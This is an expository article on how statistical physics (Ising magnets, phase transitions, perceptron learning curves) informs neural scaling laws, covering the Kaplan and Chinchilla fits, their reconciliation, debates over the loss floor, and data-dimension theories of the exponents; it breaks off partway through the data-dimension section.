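# Statistical physics and deep learning: power laws, universality and phase transitions

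## What did statistical physics lead people to expect of neural networks?

Statistical physics derives the behaviour of matter in bulk from the behaviour of its many small parts. It explains why a gas has pressure and why hot iron stops being a magnet. A neural network is also a large collection of simple interacting parts, and physicists have applied their methods to it since the early 1980s. They also brought expectations from physics, where bulk quantities often follow short formulas, materials with little in common can follow the same formula, and some materials change abruptly at a critical temperature or pressure. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still describe the approach as a mindset as much as a set of tools.

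### Networks, loss and compute

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It uses them to multiply and combine the inputs, usually in several layers, to produce an output. To train the network, a program runs examples through it, measures the error with a loss function, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, the program estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples, so each step is somewhat noisy.

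The training loss is the average loss on the training examples. The test loss is the average loss on examples not used in training, and a network generalises if its test loss is low. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A model that always assigns the right token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08, per token. Text is never fully predictable, so even the best possible model has some loss, called the loss floor. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

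### What a magnet does

The ideal gas law, pV = RT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of some 10²³ molecules without using any other information about them. Such laws exist because individual fluctuations largely cancel when averaged over many parts. In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) found the same equation in networks whose output stays the same when all their weights grow by a common factor. Training noise corresponds to temperature, half the squared length of the weight vector to volume, and weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero) to pressure. The law is exact only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Real training noise is not, but they report that the predicted changes in entropy closely matched their experiments.

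As Kinzel (1997) points out in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, nobody can calculate the full quantum mechanics of an iron magnet, but physicists learn a great deal from the Ising model, which replaces each atom with a unit that points up (+1) or down (−1). Units that agree with their neighbours have lower energy. At temperature T, a state with energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/T). This favours aligned states, but disordered states vastly outnumber them. The logarithm of the number of states is the entropy S, and the magnet settles where the free energy, E − TS, is lowest.

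In the simplest version, every unit interacts equally with every other. The average alignment m then satisfies m = tanh(Jm/T), where J is the strength of the interaction. Above the critical temperature T = J, the only solution is m = 0, so the iron is unmagnetised. Below it, two more solutions appear, one with most units pointing up and one with most pointing down. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter varies, and m is the order parameter, which is near zero in one phase and clearly non-zero in the other. Expanding the tanh for small m gives m ≈ √(3(1 − T/J)) just below the critical temperature. The order parameter therefore grows from zero as the distance to the transition raised to the power 1/2, which is called a critical exponent.

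This transition is continuous, because m starts from zero without a jump. Boiling is a first-order transition, in which the density of water at a fixed pressure drops more than a thousandfold at one temperature. In first-order transitions, the old phase can also persist in a metastable state. Very clean water can stay liquid above its boiling point for a while, and the transition temperature can depend on whether the system is being heated or cooled, which physicists call hysteresis.

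Strictly speaking, neither kind of transition exists in a finite system. A finite magnet has finitely many states, so its averages are ratios of finite sums of exponentials, and the resulting curves are smooth. But the curve steepens without limit as the magnet grows, and no instrument can distinguish a magnet of 10²³ atoms from an infinite one. Units that don't interact and respond only to an outside field h behave differently. Their alignment is tanh(h/T), which at low temperature goes from −1 to +1 over a very narrow range of field. This looks like a jump, but the range is the same for ten units as for ten billion, so it is a crossover rather than a transition. Because a single steep curve could be either, experimenters distinguish them by finite-size scaling, which means measuring systems of several sizes and checking whether the steep region narrows with size in the way a true transition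 requires.

The exponent 1/2 applies to the magnet in which every spin interacts with every other. In three-dimensional Ising magnets, where only near neighbours interact, the exponent is about 0.33. Fluids have the same exponent near the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, although they share almost no microscopic details with magnets. Physicists say that these fluids and magnets belong to the same universality class. Details such as the strength of the forces set the critical temperature and the coefficients, but the exponents depend mainly on the dimension of space, the range of the interactions and the symmetry of the order parameter.

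The explanation is the renormalization group, which Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Physicists group the units of a magnet into small blocks, replace each block with a single unit, work out how the new units interact, shrink the result back to the original scale, and repeat. With each repetition, most details of the original interactions matter less and a few matter more. At the critical point the description stops changing, so no length scale is special. A quantity with no special scale follows a power law, because if doubling x always multiplies y by the same factor, then y = a·x⁻ᵇ. Two materials whose descriptions converge on the same endpoint have the same exponents. The argument requires a notion of distance to define the blocks and a system at its critical point, and a network trained on text has no obvious equivalent of either. Power laws also arise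 in more ordinary ways (the error of an average, for example, falls as one over the square root of the sample size), so finding one is weak evidence of a critical point.

### From magnets to learning

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a memory made of Ising-like units. Each neuron is +1 or −1 and connects to all the others. Storing a set of patterns means strengthening the connection between two neurons for every pattern in which they agree and weakening it for every pattern in which they differ. When the network starts from a damaged pattern, it relaxes to the complete one. Kinzel illustrates this with 400 neurons that restore a noisy letter A while also holding 31 random patterns. Because the connections are symmetric, the network has the same dynamics as a magnet, with random errors in the neurons acting as heat. The order parameter is the overlap between the network's final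 state and the stored pattern. Daniel Amit and colleagues solved the model for infinitely many neurons and found that, without noise, recall works well up to about 0.14 patterns per neuron (Kinzel's example has 0.08), above which the overlap falls discontinuously to zero.

Hopfield had used a fixed rule to set the connections, but in 1988 Elizabeth Gardner asked how many settings of the weights would classify a given set of examples correctly. She studied the perceptron, the simplest neural network, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum. Her calculation treated the weights as the atoms and the number of mistakes as the energy. With continuous weights and random labels, solutions run out at two examples per weight, a limit that also follows from a counting formula Ludwig Schläfli published in 1852.

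These calculations usually rely on the replica method, which averages over all possible data sets by imagining n copies of the system and then letting n go to zero. The method gives exact answers when used well, but for decades nobody could justify letting n go to zero. It describes average behavior, whereas the learning theory that computer scientists were using dealt with the worst case. The standard results of that theory, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bounds, guarantee a maximum error for any distribution of inputs. In *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, Ariosto (2024) draws this contrast and considers the average case more informative about real networks.

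Average-case behaviour depends on the weights. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) reported that when the training error is a smooth function of continuously varying weights, the error on new examples eventually falls as one over the number of examples. With discrete weights, it can drop suddenly to zero. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) extended this to a general classification in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*. Smooth networks eventually follow an inverse power law, while networks with discrete weights or abrupt response functions can behave in other ways, including a sudden change from poor to perfect generalisation if the network can represent the rule exactly. Physicists had therefore published a power law for learning, with a stated exponent, about thirty years before anyone fitted one to a large language model.

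### The perceptron with binary weights

The clearest case of a jump is a perceptron with N weights, each of which can only be +1 or −1. A "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels αN random inputs, where the control parameter α is the number of examples per weight. A "student" of the same design must find weights that reproduce every label. If the student differs from the teacher in a fraction f of its weights, its error on new inputs is ε = (1/π) arccos(1 − 2f). A student with half its weights wrong therefore has an error of 1/2, the same as guessing.

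Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, explain the jump by counting. The number of students at distance f from the teacher is about exp(N·H(f)), where H(f) = −f ln f − (1−f) ln(1−f) is an entropy. A student with error ε has probability 1 − ε of getting one example right, and so probability (1 − ε) to the power αN of getting them all right. The expected number of wrong students that still fit all the data is therefore about

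exp( N · [ H(f) + α ln(1 − ε) ] ).

Because N multiplies the whole bracket, only its sign matters in a large system. There are exponentially many wrong students where the bracket is positive and essentially none where it is negative. Adding examples lowers the bracket. According to the formula, it stays positive longest for students with an error of about a quarter, and becomes negative there at α = 1.448.

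By then, better students have long been ruled out. A student with just one of its 10,000 weights wrong has an error of about 0.6%. Over 12,500 examples it would make about 80 mistakes, and a single mistake rules it out. No students of intermediate quality remain, so the error drops from a substantial value straight to zero.

Continuous weights change this because students can then be arbitrarily close to the teacher. The volume of students with error at most ε shrinks as ε to the power N, and the bracket becomes, up to a constant, ln ε + α ln(1 − ε), which is largest at ε = 1/(1 + α). By this rough count, the error declines smoothly, to about 9% at ten examples per weight and 1% at a hundred. The coefficient is not reliable, but the exponent agrees with the published result.

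The figure of 1.448 is an upper limit on where the jump happens, because a few unlucky data sets can keep the expected number of wrong students high even when a typical data set leaves none. For a typical data set, the replica method gives 1.245, and Haussler and colleagues note that exhaustive computer searches of perceptrons with up to 32 weights are consistent with this value. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) also uses it. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017), Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues put the transition at 1.249. They proved the replica formula correct but evaluated it numerically without formal error bounds, so the third decimal depends on that computation. Both values are about 1.25 examples per weight.

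Physicists had published the transition to perfect generalization by 1990, but the proofs came later. Baum and Lyuu (1991) proved in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that learning is perfect with 2.0821 examples per weight, and Lyuu and Rivin lowered that number to 1.44797 in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*. Meanwhile, *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* reported Monte Carlo simulations that confirmed the sudden learning.

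Training can fail to find the answer even when there is enough data to determine it. In Kinzel's account of training with strong noise, the free energy has two minima, one at the teacher and one at a poor student. Past the transition the poor student remains metastable, like water that is still liquid above its boiling point, so a training procedure that makes small random changes can stay stuck there. Barbier and colleagues found a similar gap without noise. The message-passing algorithm they analysed learns perfectly only above about 1.493 examples per weight. Between 1.249 and 1.493 the data determine the teacher, but the researchers knew of no efficient algorithm that finds it and tended to think that none exists.

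The jump can also disappear when the details of the problem change. When Barbier and colleagues replaced the ±1 weights with a mixture of zeros and normally distributed values, the best achievable error fell smoothly, with no transition. Haussler and colleagues give a clearer example, in which only the rule to be learned changes. The learner must discover which of N yes/no variables have to be "yes" for the answer to be "yes". If the true answer is always "yes", each random example eliminates about half of the remaining variables, and learning finishes quite suddenly after about log₂N examples. If the true answer is always "no", the error declines slowly, roughly as a power law.

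I think people who cite this literature in support of sudden jumps in modern networks often have it backwards.

Today's networks have continuous weights and mostly smooth response functions, so they fall on the gradual side of the classification by Seung and colleagues. That result concerns the far end of the learning curve, so jumps could still occur earlier, but it gives no particular reason to expect them.

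### More is different

The wider hope for sudden change comes from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from them. He argued that large collections of parts have properties that no part has, and that each level of size and complexity needs its own concepts. One of his examples was ammonia, a molecule so small that it flips rapidly between two mirror-image shapes. Much larger molecules stay in one shape, although the underlying laws are the same for both.

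Readers who apply this to neural networks expect a large network to have abilities that a small one lacks altogether. But the essay is hard to use for forecasting, because Anderson gave no rule for which properties appear or at what size, and his main point was that they are difficult to deduce from the laws governing the parts. The essay is consistent with a larger model either gaining an unexpected ability or not gaining one.

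### Three claims that could fail

A testable form of the expectation of simple aggregate laws is that test loss, minus the loss floor, falls as a power law in parameters, training data or compute. Such a formula, fitted to measurements, is called a neural scaling law. The claim fails if the plot of loss minus the floor bends on logarithmic axes, or if another curve better predicts the loss of larger models.

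Under universality, changing the architecture or the training method within a class should change the coefficient of a power law but not its exponent. Researchers have to specify beforehand which systems belong to the class. Otherwise they could assign any mismatch to a new class, and no result could refute the prediction.

The claim about transitions is that some changes sharpen without limit as the system grows. Testing it requires a control parameter, an order parameter and measurements at several sizes. The claim fails if the region where the order parameter changes steeply keeps the same width as the system grows. Candidates include grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and succeeds on unseen ones only much later. Huang and Deng describe the change from barely altering internal features to learning new ones as a crossover, and say that whether it is ever sharp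 depends on the model. They also warn that training noise varies with the parameters and the data, so a network may not settle into the kind of equilibrium that the magnet calculations assume.

Any of these claims can be made to look good after the fact. A formula with enough adjustable terms will fit existing data, and almost any result is consistent with a forecast that bigger models will be better. For an advance prediction, the author must state it before the relevant data are available, make it specific enough to fail, and compare it with a simpler method. A theory that predicts the next point gains little support if a straight line through the earlier points predicts it equally well.

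The binary perceptron meets that standard because the physicists published a number that enumeration or proof could have contradicted. Their prediction could also be compared with that of a simpler method. Haussler and colleagues calculate that the standard bounds of learning theory put perfect learning at around N to the power 3/2 examples, or on the order of 30,000 for 1,000 weights, while the physicists predicted about 1,250. But the physicists knew every rule of their system, including the distribution of the inputs and the design of the teacher. Haussler and colleagues list the need to know the input distribution as a disadvantage of their own theory. Nobody can write down that distribution for photographs or text, so a calculation about a real network has to start with a simplified model of the data. Its prediction can fail because that model is wrong, even if the physics is right.

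## Does the loss of a neural network really follow a power law?

Over the measured ranges, the loss follows a power law closely enough for engineers to plan training runs with it. It is harder to tell whether the power law is the true form or a good approximation to some other curve, because several formulas fit the same measurements almost equally well but predict different losses for models larger than any in the data.

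### The first broad measurements

Power laws appeared in learning curves well before 2017, but only in studies of single tasks. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, was the first broad survey. It covered machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and used roughly 50 years of processor time. For each task, the researchers took subsets of the training data, each about twice as large as the last, searched for the best model for each subset, and measured its error on a fixed set of unseen examples. On logarithmic axes, the errors for each task lay close to a straight line.

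Earlier theory, including calculations from statistical mechanics, mostly predicted that the error would fall as the number of examples to the power −1/2 or −1. It also predicted that the error of a fixed-size model would level off once the model ran out of capacity. The levelling off appeared as predicted. For two translation models of fixed size, a power law plus a constant matched the measurements to within 0.6%.

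The older theory predicted the right kind of curve but the wrong exponents. The measured exponents were 0.36 and 0.30 for those two models, but only 0.13 when the model could grow along with the data, which is how engineers work. Speech recognition gave 0.30, language models that predict the next character about 0.09, and models that predict the next word 0.066. These differences matter in practice. With an exponent of 1/2, halving the error takes four times as much data, while with 0.066 it takes nearly 40,000 times as much.

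The exponent also depends on what researchers count as an error. For the same image classifiers, it was 0.31 when an error meant a wrong first guess and 0.49 when it meant that the first five guesses were all wrong.

On the largest training sets in this study, the errors tended to drift above the line. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor tuning, and they usually closed much of the gap by changing the batch size and the learning rate (the size of each training step). This was reasonable, but it weakens the study as a test, because if every point above the line is put down to poor tuning, no measurement can count against the line. They also never reached the loss floor on a real task. Their well-known sketch of a learning curve shows a plateau where the model is guessing, a straight middle section and a floor, but the evidence for the floor comes from toy problems.

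### Language models in 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, narrowed the question to language and widened the range. They worked mostly at OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan is a theoretical physicist. They trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Their results fit in three short formulas:

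L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here L is the test loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The formulas for N and D apply when the other resources are plentiful, and the formula for C applies when the developer divides the compute budget optimally. Kaplan and colleagues reported that the relations held over eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in parameters and just over two in data.

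Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which reduces it by 11%. Ten times more parameters reduce the loss by 16%, and ten times more data reduces it by 20%. Halving the loss through compute alone would take 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times.

Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law and hoped that someone would find the "statistical mechanics" underlying them. They admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of the formulas, which made it difficult to say when to trust them. The formulas' status has not changed much since. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is on its way, but they still list scaling laws as simple empirical laws, alongside those of Kepler and Boyle. The comparison with Boyle's law is fair, since real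 gases depart from it at high pressure.

The 2020 formulas must also fail somewhere. They contain no loss floor, so the loss they predict falls toward zero as compute grows, which is impossible for text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated roughly where the failure should come. By their estimate, the data needed for efficient training grows slowly with compute C, as C^0.26. At that rate, the data formula predicts that loss falls only as about C^(−0.03), while the compute formula predicts C^(−0.05), so the two must eventually contradict each other. The predictions cross near 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 per token, though each figure could be off by a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues guessed that 1.7 might be close to the true unpredictability of their text.

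### A formula with a floor

The obvious fix is to add a constant to the power law. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues had already done this in 2019. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Caballero, Jaini and colleagues say they believe that formula was the first to combine model size and data. Rosenfeld noted in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) that theorists had since explained the power-law part but not the levelling off.

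The version that became standard comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The constant 1.69 is the loss floor. The middle term is the loss added by having only N parameters, which would remain even after unlimited training. The last term is the loss added by stopping after D tokens. Because these two terms each depend on only one variable, the formula implies that extra data lowers the loss of a small model and a large model by exactly the same amount.

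DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For Gopher, the formula's middle term is 0.05 and its last term is 0.25, which gives a total loss of 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss therefore came from too little data. By this formula, a smaller model trained on more data would have reached a lower loss with the same compute.

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs C ≈ 6ND operations. The N that minimises the loss for a given C grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best D grows as C^(α/(α+β)), where α and β are the exponents of N and D in the loss. The fit gave growth exponents of 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D.

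Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best model size in two ways that did not use the formula. In the first, they took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets, split each between parameters and tokens in many ways, and fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to find the minimum. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 by the first method and 0.49 by the second, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

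Kaplan and colleagues had found exponents of 0.73 for the model and 0.27 for the data. For a thousand times more compute, their advice was to make the model about 155 times larger and use 6.5 times more data, whereas the newer advice was to increase both about 32 times.

DeepMind then tested its advice. The three estimates put the best model for Gopher's computing budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters, and the team trained one with 70 billion, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large mixed collection of text, and did better on most downstream tasks. DeepMind's advice, given before the test, therefore did better than the existing rule. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, so the change in model size and data may not explain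 all of the improvement. In a smaller, better-controlled comparison at 10²¹ operations, a model with 2.8 billion parameters beat one with 4.74 billion, roughly the size that the older rule recommended.

Both experiments tested how to divide a budget. Their results are weak evidence about the shape of the curve, because many different curves have their minimum in nearly the same place.

The advice is still used as a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising the loss from a fixed training budget. Developers now train many models on far more tokens, because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training.

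### Why the two groups disagreed

Two careful groups had fitted straight lines to results from similar models and found exponents of 0.73 and 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate schedule. The learning rate normally shrinks over a run, and the loss improves as it does. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models, and read off losses partway through. Those losses were higher than they would have been if the schedule had ended at that point, so short runs seemed less useful than they were.

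Later work points mainly to other causes. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues leaving the embeddings out of their parameter count. The embeddings are the table of numbers that turns each token into a vector. Omitting them hardly matters in large models, but in small ones the table holds most of the parameters. Kaplan's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, so a model with 2 layers and a width of 128 had about 0.4 million counted parameters and 6.4 million uncounted ones. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 had 1.5 billion counted and 80 million uncounted. From the smaller model to the larger, the counted parameters grow about 3,750-fold but the total grows only about 230-fold, so an exponent based on the counted parameters will be too high. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla analysis with Kaplan's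 parameter count and small model sizes, they got an exponent close to 0.73.

Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained new models. They first copied Kaplan's set-up and reproduced the steep exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had obtained before correcting for batch size. Then they removed the differences from Hoffmann's set-up one at a time. The three that explained the gap were the omission of the last layer's compute, optimiser settings that did not suit every model size, and the length of the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, any model with fewer than about 80 million parameters would finish training before the warm-up ended, and many of Kaplan's models were about that small. After the three corrections,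 the exponent was close to Hoffmann's. Porian and colleagues also found that matching the learning-rate decay to each run was not essential, contrary to Hoffmann's explanation.

In the 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of the parameter count because doing so gave noticeably cleaner power laws. This choice also helped to bias the paper's advice. The bias was not visible in the fit, because the points did lie on a line when plotted against this count, even though the count was misleading at small sizes.

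Hoffmann's own formula needed repair as well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, became suspicious of its error bars. For the exponent of model size, the fit of the formula had an interval from 0.454 to 0.455, while the parabola method had one from 0.462 to 0.534. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that so narrow an interval would take more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had done a few hundred. They recovered most of the data from the published plots and found that the formula did not fit it well. The fitting program had stopped before it reached the best solution, and rounding had made the printed coefficients worse. Their refit is roughly

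L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.35 + 2085 / D^0.37,

which makes the best model size grow as C to the power 0.51, in line with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later repeated the analysis with deliberately distorted parameter counts, and the advice held up under fairly large distortions.

So the allocation is well supported, but the floor is not. For a model like Gopher, the original formula and the refit give nearly the same loss, 1.99 and 2.00. But the original leaves 0.30 of that loss open to improvement, and the refit only 0.18.

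### Two curves that part company

Two formulas for the loss as a function of compute C, in arbitrary units, show why the floor is hard to determine. One is a plain power law, 3C^(−0.05). The other, 1.5 + 1.5C^(−0.11), has a floor of 1.5 and an exponent more than twice as large.

| Compute C | 3C^(−0.05) | 1.5 + 1.5C^(−0.11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.40 |
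| 10,000 | 1.89 | 2.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.83 |

For sizes between 1 and 100, the curves never differ by more than about 0.02. Kaplan and colleagues report about the same variation between training runs that differ only in their random starting points, so an experimenter with one run at each size could not tell the curves apart. At a million, the gap is 0.33. Beyond that, the plain power law falls below 1.5 and approaches zero, which the other curve can never do.

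The example also explains why published exponents look inconsistent. Kaplan's exponents for parameters and data, 0.076 and 0.095, are slopes of the total loss, while Hoffmann's, 0.34 and 0.28, are slopes of the loss that remains after subtracting a floor of 1.69. In Hoffmann's formula, ten times more compute, divided well between parameters and data, removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. For a model at Chinchilla's level, with a predicted total loss of 1.94, that lowers the total by only about 4%. Anyone comparing exponents across papers has to check first whether a floor was subtracted.

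Measuring the loss over a wide range of model sizes helps to test whether it follows a power law, but may not settle the question. Kaplan's formula for parameters gives losses of 6.79, 4.02 and 2.38 at a thousand, a million and a billion parameters. If the floor is 1.7, as Kaplan and colleagues guessed, the loss above it is 5.09, 2.32 and 0.68. It falls 2.2-fold over the first factor of a thousand and 3.4-fold over the second, so its plot on logarithmic axes bends. The total loss and the loss above the floor therefore cannot both follow exact straight lines over that range, and at least one of the two standard formulas is an approximation.

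Nobody can measure the loss floor of natural text directly, so researchers choose the floor and exponent that together fit the data best. Subtracting a constant changes how a curve bends, so the choice of floor can straighten a plot that would otherwise count against the power law. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, a technical note from a company laboratory, Zhao and Ren (2026) point out that errors in the floor, slope and height are linked, which makes any forecast more uncertain. They treat the exponent as describing one family of models over the measured range.

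### Borrowed standards

Researchers in other sciences had earlier reported power laws for city sizes, earthquakes, web links and much else, often because a log-log plot looked straight. In 2009 Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman set out stricter rules in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, and some of the famous examples failed them. The rules are to estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, choose by a fixed procedure the value above which the law is supposed to hold, check whether artificial data drawn from the fitted law deviate from it as much as the real data do, and compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal distribution.

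Those rules concern distributions, which describe how often values of each size occur. A scaling law is a regression curve. The experimenter picks the model sizes and measures one loss for each, so the sizes are not a random sample and the likelihood formulas do not apply. Fitting a line to the logarithms by least squares, which Clauset and colleagues warned against for histograms, is defensible here if the errors are independent and of similar size.

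The points in a fit may not be independent, though. In one of Hoffmann's methods, the team found the best model at each of 1,500 levels of compute by interpolating between training curves, so the 1,500 results are not separate measurements.

The logic of the 2009 tests still applies. A straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence for a power law, because many smooth curves look straight over two or three orders of magnitude. Researchers also need to justify the range they fit and show that a power law does better than other formulas. Early scaling studies were uneven on these points. Kaplan and colleagues left one-layer networks out of their compute fit and reported that their formula did poorly on the smallest data sets, but they chose those limits after seeing the results. For a regression curve, the natural counterpart of the 2009 tests is to fit each formula to the smaller runs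 and see which best predicts the held-out larger ones.

### Bends and broken lines

Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed that their curves were not quite straight. Fitting the first, middle and last thirds of the best runs separately gave three different slopes. The best model size also grew more slowly at high compute than a power law allows, and they warned that they might still be overestimating it. Their formula cannot reproduce this slowdown because it makes the best size an exact power law in compute. They also chose a fitting method that gives little weight to large errors, and it treated many of the low-compute runs as outliers. Without it, the formula fitted the low-compute runs but predicted the high-compute ones badly. The choice was sensible, but the need for it is also evidence that one set of coefficients does not describe the whole range.

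One response is to allow bends. In 2023 Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed the broken neural scaling law, which for a single bend takes the form

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

When x is much smaller than d, the bracket is close to 1, and y minus the floor a falls with exponent c₀. When x is much larger than d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The bend is at d, and f controls how gradual it is. Each further bend requires multiplying by another bracket, which adds three adjustable numbers.

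With enough bends, such a formula can approximate any smooth positive curve. Caballero and colleagues prove this for the 2026 version, which handles several variables at once and can also describe a loss that gets worse, for instance when the learning rate is too high. Because a close fit from such a flexible formula proves nothing by itself, they test it on larger runs hidden from the fit. On DeepMind's Chinchilla measurements, the standard formula with one floor and two power laws missed the hidden losses by about 1.7%, and the new one by about 0.4%. On a loss of 2, an error of 1.7% is about 0.034, more than half of the 0.056 gap between Gopher and Chinchilla in Hoffmann's formula.

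For models trained with a constant learning rate, the errors were about 7% and 0.8%. Across all the comparisons, which included some downstream tasks, the new formula extrapolated best in 8 of 9 cases for language and 14 of 23 for images. Its inventors ran the comparisons themselves, but they also tested simpler related formulas that were equally flexible in principle. These mostly did worse, so the advantage does not come from flexibility alone.

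Others have changed how model size and data combine in the formula. Hoffmann's formula adds a separate term for each. Kaplan's joint formula adds the two terms inside a common power, so the value of more data depends on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) joins the two approaches and compares the result with Hoffmann's formula on several collections of training runs. On one collection, the two formulas fit almost equally well, accounting for 99.5% and 99.8% of the variation in loss. But Hoffmann's formula had about three times the error of the new one on models larger than those in the fit, and more than twice the error on larger data sets. Far outside the fitted range, the two were about equal. When they were fitted to only a thin, L-shaped subset of the runs, the error of Hoffmann's formula in that far region was six times that of the new one. However, after one further modification,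 which the paper applies to both formulas, Hoffmann's did better in the far region when both were fitted to the full set of runs.

Very different models can fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies the term to scaling laws. Czech and colleagues (2026) argue that even the parabola method, the least theoretical of Hoffmann's three, is systematically biased. One source of bias is the shape of the loss curve. As model size grows at a fixed budget, the loss due to limited model size falls with one exponent and the loss due to limited data rises with another. The curve is therefore lopsided whenever the exponents differ, and a symmetric parabola slightly misplaces its minimum.

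Better formulas reduce the error just beyond the data, but the main risk in extrapolation remains: the curve may bend too far from the data for the fit to predict it. Caballero and colleagues simulated measurements without noise, equivalent to averaging over infinitely many training runs. Even then, their formula predicted the loss after a bend only if some of the fitted points were close enough to the bend.

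## Can theory predict the exponents?

An engineer who fits a scaling law learns the exponent only after training the models. A theory might predict it beforehand from properties of the data or the network. Most theories of scaling show that the loss falls as a power law if the data have a certain structure, but the exponent depends on a parameter that the theorist is free to choose, so they can fit almost any measured slope. A few tie the exponent to a quantity that can be measured separately, so researchers can test them by comparing the predicted exponent with the observed one.

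### The dimension of the data

A photograph contains thousands of pixel values, but photographs of one chair on a turntable differ only in the chair's angle. They lie along a one-dimensional curve in the space of all possible images. Such a curve, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, is a manifold, and its intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent directions along it. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that d sets the exponent for model size.

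Their argument starts with a smooth function on a d-dimensional cube. A model approximates it by cutting the cube into small cubes of side s and fitting a separate linear function in each one. There are s^(−d) small cubes, and each needs a fixed number of parameters, so N is proportional to s^(−d). Within a small cube, a linear function misses the smooth one by an amount proportional to s², and squaring the error gives s⁴. Since s is proportional to N^(−1/d), the loss falls as

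L ∝ N^(−4/d).

The argument also applies to many neural networks, because a common type of unit, the ReLU, makes the network a piecewise linear function. It applies to the cross-entropy loss of language models too, because that loss approaches its minimum in the same way as a squared error. In a real network, d is the intrinsic dimension of the data as the network represents them, which may be far smaller than the number of inputs.

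The formula would also explain why power laws hold over such long ranges. Halving s takes 2^d times as many parameters, which is 16 times for d = 4 but about 10¹⁵ times for d = 50.

The 4 follows from assuming smoothness, a single well-defined dimension and the piecewise linear picture, but d can be measured. Sharma and Kaplan measured d by comparing each data point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. Volume grows as the distance to the power d, so in high dimensions the two distances are nearly equal. Their median ratio is 2^(1/d), or 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.008 in ninety. High dimensions are therefore hard to measure, and the method is fairly accurate only up to about 20.

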